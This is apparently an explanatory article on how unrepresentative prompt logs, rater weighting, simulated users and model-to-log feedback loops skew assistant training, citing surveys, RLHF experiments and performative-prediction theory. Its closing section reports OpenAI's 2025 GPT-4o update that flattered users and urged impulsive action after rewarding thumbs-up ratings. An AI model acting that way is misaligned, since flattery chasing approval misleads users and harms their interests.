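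Suppose software guesses from the text whether a user is 65 or over. It correctly identifies 80% of older users and wrongly labels 5% of younger users as older. In the sample with one prompt per user, it will label 1,325 people as older, but about a third of them (445) will be younger. If the developer uses these labels to weight the older group to 24%, the health estimate is 10.1%. The estimate would be 9.3% without weights and 10.9% if the same two groups were based on users' real ages, so the guessed labels achieve only about half of the correction.

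That calculation assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to the request. If the software treats a question about arthritis as a sign of old age, it will misclassify many younger people who ask about arthritis. Older people will then seem to ask about health more often than they do, and weighting will exaggerate the error. Names at least avoid this circularity, since they don't depend on what someone asks.

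Zou considered a related shortcut, inferring how AI use varies with income and employment from how it varies with age and education. The main results don't use it because it would have cut the effective sample size to about 890 and Zou could not test the assumption behind it.

Inferring users' traits also intrudes on their privacy. A label such as "probably Muslim" is new and sensitive information about someone, whether or not it is correct, and a user who agreed to training on her chats may not have expected the company to guess her religion. A less intrusive method is to invite a random sample of users to answer a few questions about themselves, explain the purpose clearly, and use their answers only for choosing and weighting prompts. Some people will refuse, and the developer will have to allow for that, but it will know which answers are missing, whereas a classifier labels everyone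 without showing which labels are wrong.

### Why a huge log doesn't cure selection

The size of a company's log usually doesn't make up for the people who aren't in it, even if the company has hundreds of millions of users. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an identity that shows why.

Take a population of N people. Let G be the quantity of interest for each person, such as 1 if their request is about health and 0 otherwise. Let R be 1 if the person is in the data and 0 if not, and let f = n/N be the fraction who are. The average of G among the people in the data is E(RG)/E(R), where E means the average over the whole population. Subtracting the true average gives

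error = E(RG)/E(R) − E(G) = Cov(R, G)/f

Cov, the covariance, measures how far being in the data goes together with a high value of G. It equals the correlation ρ between R and G multiplied by their standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and that of G is σ, so

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Meng calls the three terms data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity is exact and holds regardless of how people came to be in the data. If the data include everyone the pool covers, the error equals the coverage bias, C − T.

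In a random sample, ρ is tiny, about 1/√N, which offsets the small fraction sampled. People who select themselves can have a much larger ρ. In a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. That looks negligible, but it is roughly 75 times what random sampling would produce among 230 million eligible voters. Setting the squared error equal to that of a random sample gives the size of random sample that would be equally accurate:

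n_eff ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

If 1% of voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered, the result would have been as accurate as a random sample of about 400. This equivalent sample size accounts for bias, unlike the earlier formula for n_eff, which counts only the precision lost to unequal weights.

Suppose a hypothetical assistant's pool covers 27 million American adults, a tenth of the total. Health makes up 8% of their requests, while the true share for all adults is 11%. The correlation between being in the pool and asking about health is only −0.032, but the pool estimates the health share no more accurately than a random sample of about 109 people would. Meng warns that with data like this, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Drawing a million prompts from the pool instead of 10,000 would shrink the standard error, but the estimate would stay near 8%.

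The identity also applies to the training objective, because J is an average. If G is the reward for the assistant's answer to a person's request, a positive ρ means people the assistant serves well are more likely to be in the log. The developer will then overestimate how well the assistant would serve everyone.

### The vaccine surveys

Researchers can rarely measure ρ, because they seldom know the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with the official figures:

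| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The official count also had errors, so the researchers repeated the analysis assuming it was off by 5% or 10%.

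All three surveys used weights. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not by education or race, and people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, remained underrepresented by almost 20 points. Household Pulse weighted by education and race too and matched the population on both, but its vaccination estimate was still far too high. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, its error rose from one point to two, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey at the time. Weighting by the right variables clearly helped, but the researchers concluded that recruitment mattered at least as much.

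Axios-Ipsos recruited by post from a list of home addresses and gave tablets to people without internet access. Household Pulse could reach only the 81% or so of households for which it had a phone number or email address. A prompt pool resembles the Facebook survey more than either, because it comes from people who were already using one company's product.

Small surveys aren't always more accurate. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with the vaccination rate among adults under 60 and found a median error of 9.8 points, with most surveys overestimating the rate. But the larger survey was less accurate in India, where *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37 points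 for a survey with about 25,000 responses and 14 points for one with about 2,700.

A biased log can mislead a developer about trends. The two large American surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising, because their errors grew over the spring. This could have happened even if the habits of the people who answered did not change. As vaccination came to depend more on personal choice than on eligibility, it may have become more closely linked to willingness to answer a survey.

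Vaccination may be an unusually hard case, since people who answer health surveys may also be more likely to get vaccinated. Requests for recipes probably have a smaller ρ, but a developer can't measure it from the log alone and needs at least a small sample of people recruited in some other way.

### Weighting the people who judge

The most direct test of demographic weighting in alignment training concerns raters, the people who judge answers. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) describes Democratic Preference Optimization, a method that borrows from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by a lottery designed to make the group resemble the public.

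The study used PRISM, a dataset that records who its raters are as well as which answers they preferred. The part used for training had 1,394 raters. Quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment status, gender and age came from US population figures. A panel could deviate from each target by up to a tenth of that target, and the largest panel that met all seven sets of quotas had 145 people. Many panels could meet them, so an algorithm called LEXIMIN assigned each possible panel a probability of being chosen. It sets these probabilities so that the person least likely to be selected has as high a chance as possible, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on.

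There are two ways to use this lottery. The Hard Panel method draws one panel and trains only on its members' preferences. The Soft Panel method keeps everyone and weights each rater by π_i, the chance that the lottery would select them:

L_soft = Σ_i π_i L_i / Σ_i π_i

L_i is the average training loss on rater i's comparisons, so a rater who made hundreds of comparisons has no more influence than one with the same π_i who made ten. The weight is π_i, whereas Horvitz–Thompson weights are 1/π_i because they undo a selection that has already happened. Here the lottery favours people from scarce groups, and weighting by π_i reproduces its average effect without drawing a panel. L_soft exactly equals the average of the Hard Panel loss over all the panels the lottery might draw.

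Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They measured the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. In the table, a model gets four points each time it comes first and none when it comes last.

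| Training data for the 8B model | Raters | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | 1.49 |

The smaller models ranked in the same order, and the gaps grew with model size. At 8B, the Hard Panel model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of comparisons, and the Soft Panel model did so in 52.0%.

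The researchers interpret this as evidence that representative raters produce a model closer to the public's values. The Soft Panel result supports that, though the effect is small and may come partly from counting raters equally, which the unweighted training didn't do. The Hard Panel result is harder to explain this way, because the two methods have the same objective on average. If representativeness were the reason for the Hard Panel's success, the Soft Panel should have done nearly as well, but the gap between them is about six times the gap between the Soft Panel and no weighting.

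One possible reason is luck, because the researchers drew only one panel. Another is repetition, because every model had the same number of updates, so the Hard Panel model trained on each comparison about 20 times and the unweighted model trained on each one twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the Hard Panel and US-subset models with fewer updates, and the order didn't change, but the Hard Panel model still trained on each comparison about 12 times. Drawing ten panels, and ten random groups of 145 for comparison, would show how much the quotas matter.

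Also, only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the United States. The rest matched American quotas but lived in Britain or elsewhere. A Methodist widow in Leeds may fill the same quotas as one in Ohio but hold different views on guns or health insurance.

This method weights raters, and its quotas aren't based on what anyone asked. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so choosing a rater also meant choosing that person's prompts, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A developer could use the same lottery to choose which users supply prompts, but nobody has shown that this would improve a model. The developer would also need to know each user's religion, ethnicity and marital status. Sana and colleagues, who worked with anonymous rater IDs, warn that using such data raises concerns about privacy and misuse.

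### Hidden weights in preference fitting

Even when a developer has chosen its prompts and raters carefully, the method used to learn from the raters' preferences can change how much each person counts. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the standard method gives less influence to people with strong preferences.

A reward model usually assumes that everyone shares a single set of scores, r, and that people choose between answers A and B with some randomness:

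P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developer fits the scores so that these probabilities match people's choices. Suppose the assistant can answer a question about painkillers briefly (A) or with a warning about other medicines (B). Seventy percent of people prefer the brief answer by 1 unit on this scale. The other 30% take several medicines and prefer the warning by 5 units. The average preference for the brief answer is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the warning is better for the group as a whole.

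According to the formula, people in the first group choose the brief answer 73.1% of the time and people in the second group 0.7% of the time. Overall, the brief answer wins 51.4% of comparisons, so the reward model gives it the higher score. If the 30% preferred the warning by 50 units, the brief answer would still win 51.2%. The result barely changes because the second group already chooses the warning almost every time, so a stronger preference has little effect on their choices.

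Aouad and colleagues derive the weights implied by a simple reward model in which the differences between answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted preferences are proportional to an average in which each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing A. The weight is largest for undecided people and approaches zero for people who almost always choose the same way. For a single choice, p(1 − p) is 0.197 when p is 73.1% and 0.007 when p is 0.7%, a ratio of about 30 to 1. A developer could give older people a weight of 2.18 to make up for their small numbers, but the fitting could remove much of that influence if they had firm views.

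The researchers propose a different loss, which rewards the model only for predicting which answer each person picks, regardless of its confidence. They tested it on 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's survey answers. The learned scores disagreed with the group's average preference on about 12% of answer pairs with standard fitting and about 8% with the new loss.

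This method's guarantee holds only if people's preferences vary symmetrically around the average. In the painkiller example they don't, and the new loss would also choose the brief answer because it wins most comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that no method can recover the average preference from such comparisons in every case. A developer that wants the 30% to count in proportion to what is at stake for them has to collect more information, such as ratings of how much better one answer is, or write a rule that requires the warning.

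## Collecting prompts from people the logs omit

A developer can't reweight requests it doesn't have, so it has to collect them. It can do this in at least six ways. Most of the entries below are inferences.

| Method | People it can reach | Main cost | How the prompts differ from spontaneous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited panel | People who join paid studies, including some non-users | Participants' time | People ask because a study pays them to |
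| Free supervised access | Non-users who lack a device, money or confidence | Devices and helpers | People test the assistant and may avoid private subjects |
| Interviews turned into prompts | People who would never type a request | Interviewers' time | The wording is someone else's |
| Helpline or public service records | People who already ask for help elsewhere | Consent and removing personal details | People were addressing an adviser |
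| Paid prompt writing | Speakers of a chosen language, or people in a chosen job | A fee per prompt | Writers imagine a need and describe it fully |
| Simulated users | Nobody new | Computing | Messages are longer, politer and more alike |

Online panels can't reach people who aren't online. To include a retired bus driver who has no smartphone, a developer could lend him a tablet for a month and have a helper at the library show him how it works without suggesting questions. A month is better than an afternoon because the things he needs help with, such as a letter from the pension office, probably won't come up in a single session. This may be the best way to learn what non-users would ask, but it is slow and expensive, and the datasets described below all used cheaper methods.

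### PRISM

The dataset that Sana and colleagues used for their lottery of raters came from a recruited panel. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. The participants lived in 38 countries and were born in 75. In Britain and the United States, the researchers matched samples of 300 people to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, though some imbalance remained. Elsewhere they ran 33 country studies with quotas, so that Prolific's many European workers wouldn't greatly outnumber people from other regions. Participants in the full dataset are still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

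About 84% of participants said they had used a language model, directly or inside another product. The remaining 240 or so hadn't, or didn't know they had. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, or about £2 for each of the 8,011 conversations. This excludes Prolific's fees but includes pay for completing a long survey and rating responses, as well as writing the prompts.

The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer and continued with the highest-rated model.

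These instructions strongly affected what people asked. Unguided conversations were more often about recipes, travel and popular culture. The values conversations were more often about relationships, jobs and religion, and the controversial ones about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict. A developer that wants everyday requests would do better to use only the 3,113 unguided conversations (39% of the total), although even those came from people who had to think of something to ask, whether or not they needed anything that day.

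The topics people raised differed only modestly between demographic groups. The researchers sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, then tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted each topic, after controlling for the type of conversation. About 11% of the relationships were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people born outside the United States asked less about abortion. But 84% of small clusters of very similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw.

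This is mildly reassuring for a developer with a skewed log. But everyone compared had joined the same online panel, so the comparison may understate how much people who rarely go online differ from others. A broad topic such as health can also hide the difference between a question about running shoes and one about insulin.

The choice of participants also affected how the models ranked. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral's 7B model ranked seven places higher among people born in Africa. Some of this may be noise, since random groups of 100 people also varied a lot in which models they preferred.

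Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew 100 people, took the model those people had rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited others. In the US sample, models chosen by groups of 100 men tended to suit the whole sample less well than models chosen by representative groups. Models chosen by groups of 100 White people suited the whole sample better than those chosen by representative groups, but suited non-White participants worse. Participants picked even the most popular model only 45% of the times they saw it.

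As in the lottery experiment, the groups differed in both what they asked and what they liked, so these results can't isolate the effect of the prompts.

### Recruited datasets since 2025

Most non-users recruited to a panel soon start using language models. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original participants for *PRISM-X* in September 2025, at £12 an hour. The share of this group who had never used a language model had fallen from 19.4% in 2023 to 2.1%. People who return for a second AI study may be unusually interested in AI, but a developer should still expect to recruit new non-users for each round.

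The follow-up also tested whether data from recruited participants improve a model for those participants. The researchers trained a small Llama model on everyone's PRISM preferences and compared it blind with the original and two personalised versions. Participants preferred its first answer in 28.5% of trials and the original's in 22.0%. Much of the advantage came from longer answers. The researchers didn't train a model on the same amount of data from a narrower group, so the study can't show whether the panel's diversity helped.

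*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, against 1% in PRISM. Participants were paid $28 to $90 an hour. Some conversations opened with a fixed prompt, which makes it possible to see how people disagree about the same question. Others opened with a prompt that the participant wrote, and only these prompts can help to fill a gap in a log.

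The same project found that recruited people's judgments can have little effect on a model if the answers they choose between are all alike. Models trained on choices between ordinary sampled answers barely moved towards the values the researchers were trying to teach. When the choices were instead between four answers that a model had been told to write to represent diverse values, the trained models beat the originals about 70–90% of the time.

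*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that *HUMAINE*, a comparison of 28 models, recruited 23,404 people through Prolific, stratified by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. That is about 15 times as many participants as PRISM had, but they all came from Britain and the United States, the two countries PRISM already covered best.

### Interviews, service records and paid writers

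Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, combined several of these methods to collect health questions in India. They interviewed five civil-society organisations that work with local communities and drew themes from the interviews, such as maternal health and care for older relatives. Then they paid 15 people to write questions on these themes in Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam, as if asking a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. The 810 questions cost 10 rupees each, or 8,100 rupees (less than $100) in total. That total excludes recruitment, training and checking, and the organisations gave their time for free.

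Some of these organisations already ran chatbots, and two shared real questions with their users' consent. The researchers removed duplicates and personal details, and the workers translated the remaining English questions, adding local context. This produced another 780 questions.

The published examples suggest that written questions give more context than real ones. One real question was "Tell me about implants." One written question described a woman who had a Caesarean six years ago, whose relatives say it is time for another child, and who wants to know whether a normal delivery would be difficult. Much of this difference probably arose because workers were instructed to include relevant context and link related questions. A model trained only on the written questions would get little practice at working out what someone means by a short, ambiguous question like the one about implants.

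The workers were aged 19 to 36, nearly all had gone to university, and all regularly used chatbots. The interviews supplied some of the missing topics, but young people already familiar with AI wrote the questions, including those about older relatives. A developer could improve on this by hiring older writers or by asking community workers to write down their clients' own words.

*UPDESH* (2025) extended the method by adding education, finance and law, and collected 4,399 questions in 11 Indian languages. Paid writing is also useful when a developer needs certain requests before users send them. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) mentions a project that paid native speakers of eight languages to write 900 harmful prompts.

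Recordings from a telephone helpline could include people who have never used a chatbot, but the recordings would need more work. A caller often describes only part of a problem and waits for the adviser to ask about the rest, so the first sentence may not work as a prompt. Someone who told a charity about her debts also hasn't agreed to let a company train a model on her call, so the developer should ask her separately.

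### Simulated users

Simulating people missing from the logs with a language model costs almost nothing, but the simulated users in *PRISM-X* differed from the real ones. GPT-4o played each returning participant, using that person's profile and the same instructions. It favoured general policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only the real people raised abortion, British immigration or events after GPT-4o's training data ended. The simulated users also resembled one another far more than the real ones did, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing. An AI grader gave the real messages 7.3 out of 10 for naturalness and the simulated ones 2.3.

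Newer models do better, but a gap remains. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave 24 simulators the goals of real WildChat users and compared the simulators' behavior with the users'. On coding tasks, the best simulator's divergence from real users was 0.246, while two matched groups of real users differed by only 0.028. The gap was wider for writing. These simulators were given the users' goals, but one standing in for the bus driver would also have to predict what the driver wanted.

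Simulated users differ from real ones even when the simulator is asked to write more like a person. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated search users wrote 37.5 words per message and real ones 12.8. Software could still easily tell the two apart after the researchers tried telling the model to be terse and showing it real examples. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers volunteered information and stayed patient when an AI agent made mistakes. Agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. A model trained on these simulated customers would get too little practice with vague or annoyed people.

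Simulators may also be less reliable for people who don't speak standard American English. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's success with simulated and real customers. The average difference was 11.7 percentage points for White American speakers of standard English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people under 35, it was 13.0 points for standard English speakers, 15.6 for Kenyans and 18.9 for Indians. Most groups had only about 40 people, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

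The obvious remedy is to train the simulator on real users. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, did this with 343,951 WildChat conversations, and the resulting model, UserLM-8b, wrote much more like a person than GPT-4o did. But such a simulator learns from the same people who are already in the log. Suppose it learns their habits perfectly, and a share C of their requests are about health. If simulated prompts make up a share s of the prompt set, the share of health requests in the set is

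(1 − s) × C + s × C = C

Adding more simulated prompts does not change the coverage bias. If the developer asks the simulator for prompts from people over 65, it will get the kinds of requests older users make. This repeats the assumption behind weighting, that older non-users want the same things as older users.

UserLM-8b's results fit this argument. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5.6 on new WildChat users and 14.9 on PRISM participants. This was the largest proportional increase of any model compared, although UserLM-8b still predicted both groups best. When the researchers gave the model each user's goal, its perplexity was only 4.3 on WildChat and 7.4 on PRISM. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in predicting what unfamiliar people want, though PRISM's conversations also differed from WildChat's in being guided.

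Some researchers are more optimistic about simulated users. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in testing assistants. *PRISM-X* partly supports this, since its simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants, though they predicted individual favourites poorly. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that many failures come from asking a trained assistant to play a user. Kang instead gives a life story to a base model, which has had only pretraining, and finds that its answers match those of real survey groups more closely, including underrepresented groups.

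Base models may well contain more information about non-users than a company's log does, because non-users also write online. But while Kang could check the simulated answers against a real survey, a developer has no such record of what non-users would ask an assistant. Collecting that record would reduce the developer's need for the simulator. Simulated users are more useful for adding follow-up messages to requests that real people supplied. Naous and colleagues likewise recommend working with real people to learn about a specific group.

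### Joining recruited prompts to the log

Suppose a public service wants its assistant to serve all adults, 40% of whom have never used one. It has 45,000 logged prompts, one from each of 45,000 users, and 5,000 recruited prompts, four from each of 1,250 non-users. If it merges the two files, non-users will supply only 10% of the prompts.

The service first needs common categories of request. The same people or software should classify both sets without knowing which prompts came from which, or differences in labelling could look like differences in need. The results might be:

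| Type of request | Logged | Recruited | Files merged | Recruited prompts at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8% | 18% | 9.0% | 12.0% |
| Benefits and official forms | 4% | 16% | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| Writing and editing | 28% | 12% | 26.4% | 21.6% |
| Coding | 10% | 1% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| Trying out the assistant | 1% | 13% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Everything else | 49% | 40% | 48.1% | 45.4% |

Next it should test how much the sources differ. Mehri and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also works here:

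JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

P and Q are the two sets of shares, M is their average, and KL is the measure used in the drift penalty. Identical sources score zero, and two random halves of the log would score almost zero. These two sources score 0.10.

With samples this large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the service must also check the size and cause of each one. The gap for health is 10 points, about 14 times its standard error even if the correlation between prompts from the same person is 0.2. To see whether the health questions themselves differ, the service can train a classifier to tell logged ones from recruited ones, as *AutoSim* did with real and simulated messages. If the classifier can do this, someone should read the prompts it separates most easily. Long, polite messages addressed to a researcher are a side effect of recruitment, but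 questions about the price of insulin probably reflect a real need.

Participants may have written the 13% of recruited prompts that try out the assistant because they were new to it or because they were in a study. The service can compare these prompts with the first messages of people who recently signed up on their own. If those people rarely send such messages, the service should drop these prompts from the recruited set. The other categories then make up a larger share of that set, and health rises from 12.0% to 13.1% of the mix.

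Finally, the service has to state a mixing share, λ:

D = (1 − λ) × D_log + λ × D_recruited

D_log and D_recruited are the prompt distributions of the two sources. Here λ is 0.4 because non-users make up 40% of the target population. The number of prompts in each file does not affect λ. If the service thinks the non-users' share could be from 30% to 50%, it should report that health prompts could make up 11% to 13% of the mix before it drops any prompts.

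The service could keep all 50,000 prompts and give each recruited prompt six times the weight of a logged one, which would reduce the effective sample size to 25,000. Using all 5,000 recruited prompts and drawing 7,500 from the log would be safer for a long training run, where weights may lose their effect. To use the whole log without weights, the service would need 30,000 recruited prompts. At PRISM's rate of about £2 per conversation, the extra 25,000 would cost roughly £50,000, and probably more if the non-users are hard to reach.

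## Correcting for the previous model's effect on the logs

Recruiting people who are missing from the log doesn't correct for how an assistant has changed the requests of the people in it. If Lantern 2 wrote poor Swahili, some of its users will have switched to English, and a developer that trains Lantern 3 on their requests will give it too little practice in Swahili. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's behaviour changes the logs its successor trains on.

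### Five routes from a model to its successor

Suppose a woman asks an assistant about a rash and it only tells her to see a doctor. She may stop using the assistant, or keep asking it for recipes but not about her health. She may discover that she gets a fuller answer if she says she is a nursing student, in which case the log records a patient's question as a student's. If she continues the conversation, the unhelpful reply becomes part of the prefix for her next message. If the assistant then assures her that the rash is harmless, she may press the thumbs-up button before she knows whether that is true.

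| Route | Effect on the next log | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users avoid what the model refuses or does badly | Those requests become rarer | Inferred |
| Users reword requests to suit the model | The wording reflects the model's quirks | Direct within conversations, inferred for lasting habits |
| Dissatisfied users leave | All their requests disappear | Direct for overall use, inferred for particular groups |
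| Later turns contain the model's replies | Prefixes carry its style and mistakes | Direct |
| Ratings reward what pleases at once | The feedback favours flattery | Direct |

Rewording is easy to see within a conversation. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat. It classed 26.5% as new attempts at an earlier request with feedback added, and another 4.8% as plain repeats. These counts don't show whether people used the new wording in their next conversation.

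Avoidance is harder to observe, because a request that nobody sends leaves no trace. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that refusals made up about 2.5% of the replies they sampled from Chatbot Arena and fewer than 1% of those from WildChat. The models may have been willing to answer most requests, or people may have learned what not to ask. Daepp and Slaughter found a large amount of English where models handled local languages badly, which is consistent with avoidance but doesn't prove it.

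The best evidence that a model affects how much people use it comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested each new public version against the old one for a week on random groups of users. The most successful version raised the average share of the week in which people used the product by 8.8%. Because the groups were random, the model must have caused most of that difference, and the better version's log would contain more requests from those users. The experiments don't show which kinds of people or requests a worse version loses. These characters are built for companionship and entertainment, so their users may come and go more easily than people who use an assistant for work.

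### How a minority request disappears

Suppose that 10% of what people need is of type B, such as help with letters in Swahili, and that this never changes. The model handles B badly. Each time the developer retrains it, 80% of the B requests return in the next log, along with 95% of the others, and nobody new joins. After t rounds, B's share of the log is

B_t = 0.1 × 0.8^t / (0.1 × 0.8^t + 0.9 × 0.95^t)

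This gives 4.5% after five rounds and 2.0% after ten, as the second column of the table shows. The calculation assumes that the model stays equally bad at B, but it may well get worse with fewer B prompts to learn from. In the third column, B's return rate drops by one percentage point for every point of share B has lost. The last column goes back to fixed rates and adds newcomers. In each round, they send a tenth as many requests as the log contained at the start, and 10% of those requests are B.

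| Rounds | Fixed return rates | B's return rate falls with its share | Fixed rates, with newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Long run | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |

Newcomers keep B in the log, but in the long run B has only about a quarter of its true share. A developer that knew the return rates could correct for the loss by weighting requests. After five rounds without newcomers, each B request would have to count (0.95/0.8)^5, or about 2.4, times as much as any other. But the developer rarely knows these rates, because the log doesn't show whether a user stopped asking for letters because the letters were bad or because they had no more to write.

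Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, analysed this process for any system that learns from its own users. In their model, the expected number of users in group k changes from one round to the next as follows:

λ_k(t+1) = λ_k(t) × ν(R_k) + b_k

Here λ_k is the number of users in the group, and R_k is their average loss, a measure of how badly the system serves them. The function ν gives the share who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b_k is the number of newcomers. The columns of the table are simple cases of this formula, with requests in place of users.

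A group can disappear even if it starts out as large as the other group. In one of the paper's simulations, two groups of equal size begin with a classifier that is about equally accurate for both. By chance, slightly fewer people from one group stay, so the next classifier fits the other group a little better, and more of the first group leave. After 500 rounds, almost nobody is left in the first group.

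Hashimoto and colleagues also tested people's reactions to autocomplete systems trained on different mixes of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They paid participants to copy out tweets in one of the two dialects, and 1,000 people then reported how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers in their simulation because a live experiment over many rounds would have cost too much. The decline in minority users is therefore a projection from what people said they would do after typing other people's words.

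### When repeated retraining settles

A developer might hope that the log and the model eventually stop changing each other. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this happens. They write D(θ) for the data that people produce after the developer releases a model with parameters θ, so the prompt distribution now depends on the model. Repeated retraining follows the rule

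θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_t)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again.

A stable model can still serve people badly. Suppose the model has a single length setting, and the best answer to a quick question has 100 words while the best letter has 500. Half of what people need is letters, but they ask for fewer of them when the model's answers are short. The share of letters in the log rises linearly with the length setting, from zero at 100 words to 25% at 300 and 50% at 500. If letters have a share q of the log, the best setting for that log is 100 + 400q words. If the developer starts at 300 words, repeated retraining gives 200, then 150, then 125, and the setting approaches 100.

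The model stays there, with a perfect score of 20 on the quick questions that are now all the log contains. But half of what people need is letters, and across everything they need, the model scores 12, while the original 300-word model would have scored 16.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest possible loss on the data it produces. One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. If the model predicted more boldly than it does at the stable point, the coin would become easier to predict and the loss would fall. Retraining never finds the bolder prediction, because each round treats the data as fixed. Yet aiming for the optimal model wouldn't help the people who need letters. The 100-word model is optimal as well as stable, since the only way to get a perfect score is to drive them away. To notice the problem,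 the developer has to test every version on a fixed set of needs.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which means it curves upward everywhere by at least γ. It must also be smooth, which means its slope never changes faster than a rate β. And people must react only weakly to the model. If the data move by at most ε for each unit of change in the parameters, ε must be less than γ/β. The length example settles because each change in length leads to a change half as large in the next round. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the conditions fails. The loss of a large neural network isn't convex, so a developer can't use the theorem to predict whether an assistant and its log will settle.

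Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about cases where the model strongly influences the data. Retraining can settle on the part of the data that doesn't depend on the model, even when that part is small. Suppose a language model trains in each round on 10% fresh human text and 90% text from its predecessor. The gap between the model and the human text shrinks by a tenth each round, so 35% of it is left after ten rounds. If the developer also keeps all the old data, progress is much slower, and each tenfold increase in the number of rounds eventually removes only about a fifth of the remaining gap.

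This result requires every relevant context to stay in the data, and it assumes that training finds the best prediction for each context separately, as the lookup table did. Hardt therefore gives some reason to expect that an assistant's answers to common requests will recover from its predecessor's influence, but no reason to expect requests to return once people have stopped making them.

### What ratings reward

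On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admits that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

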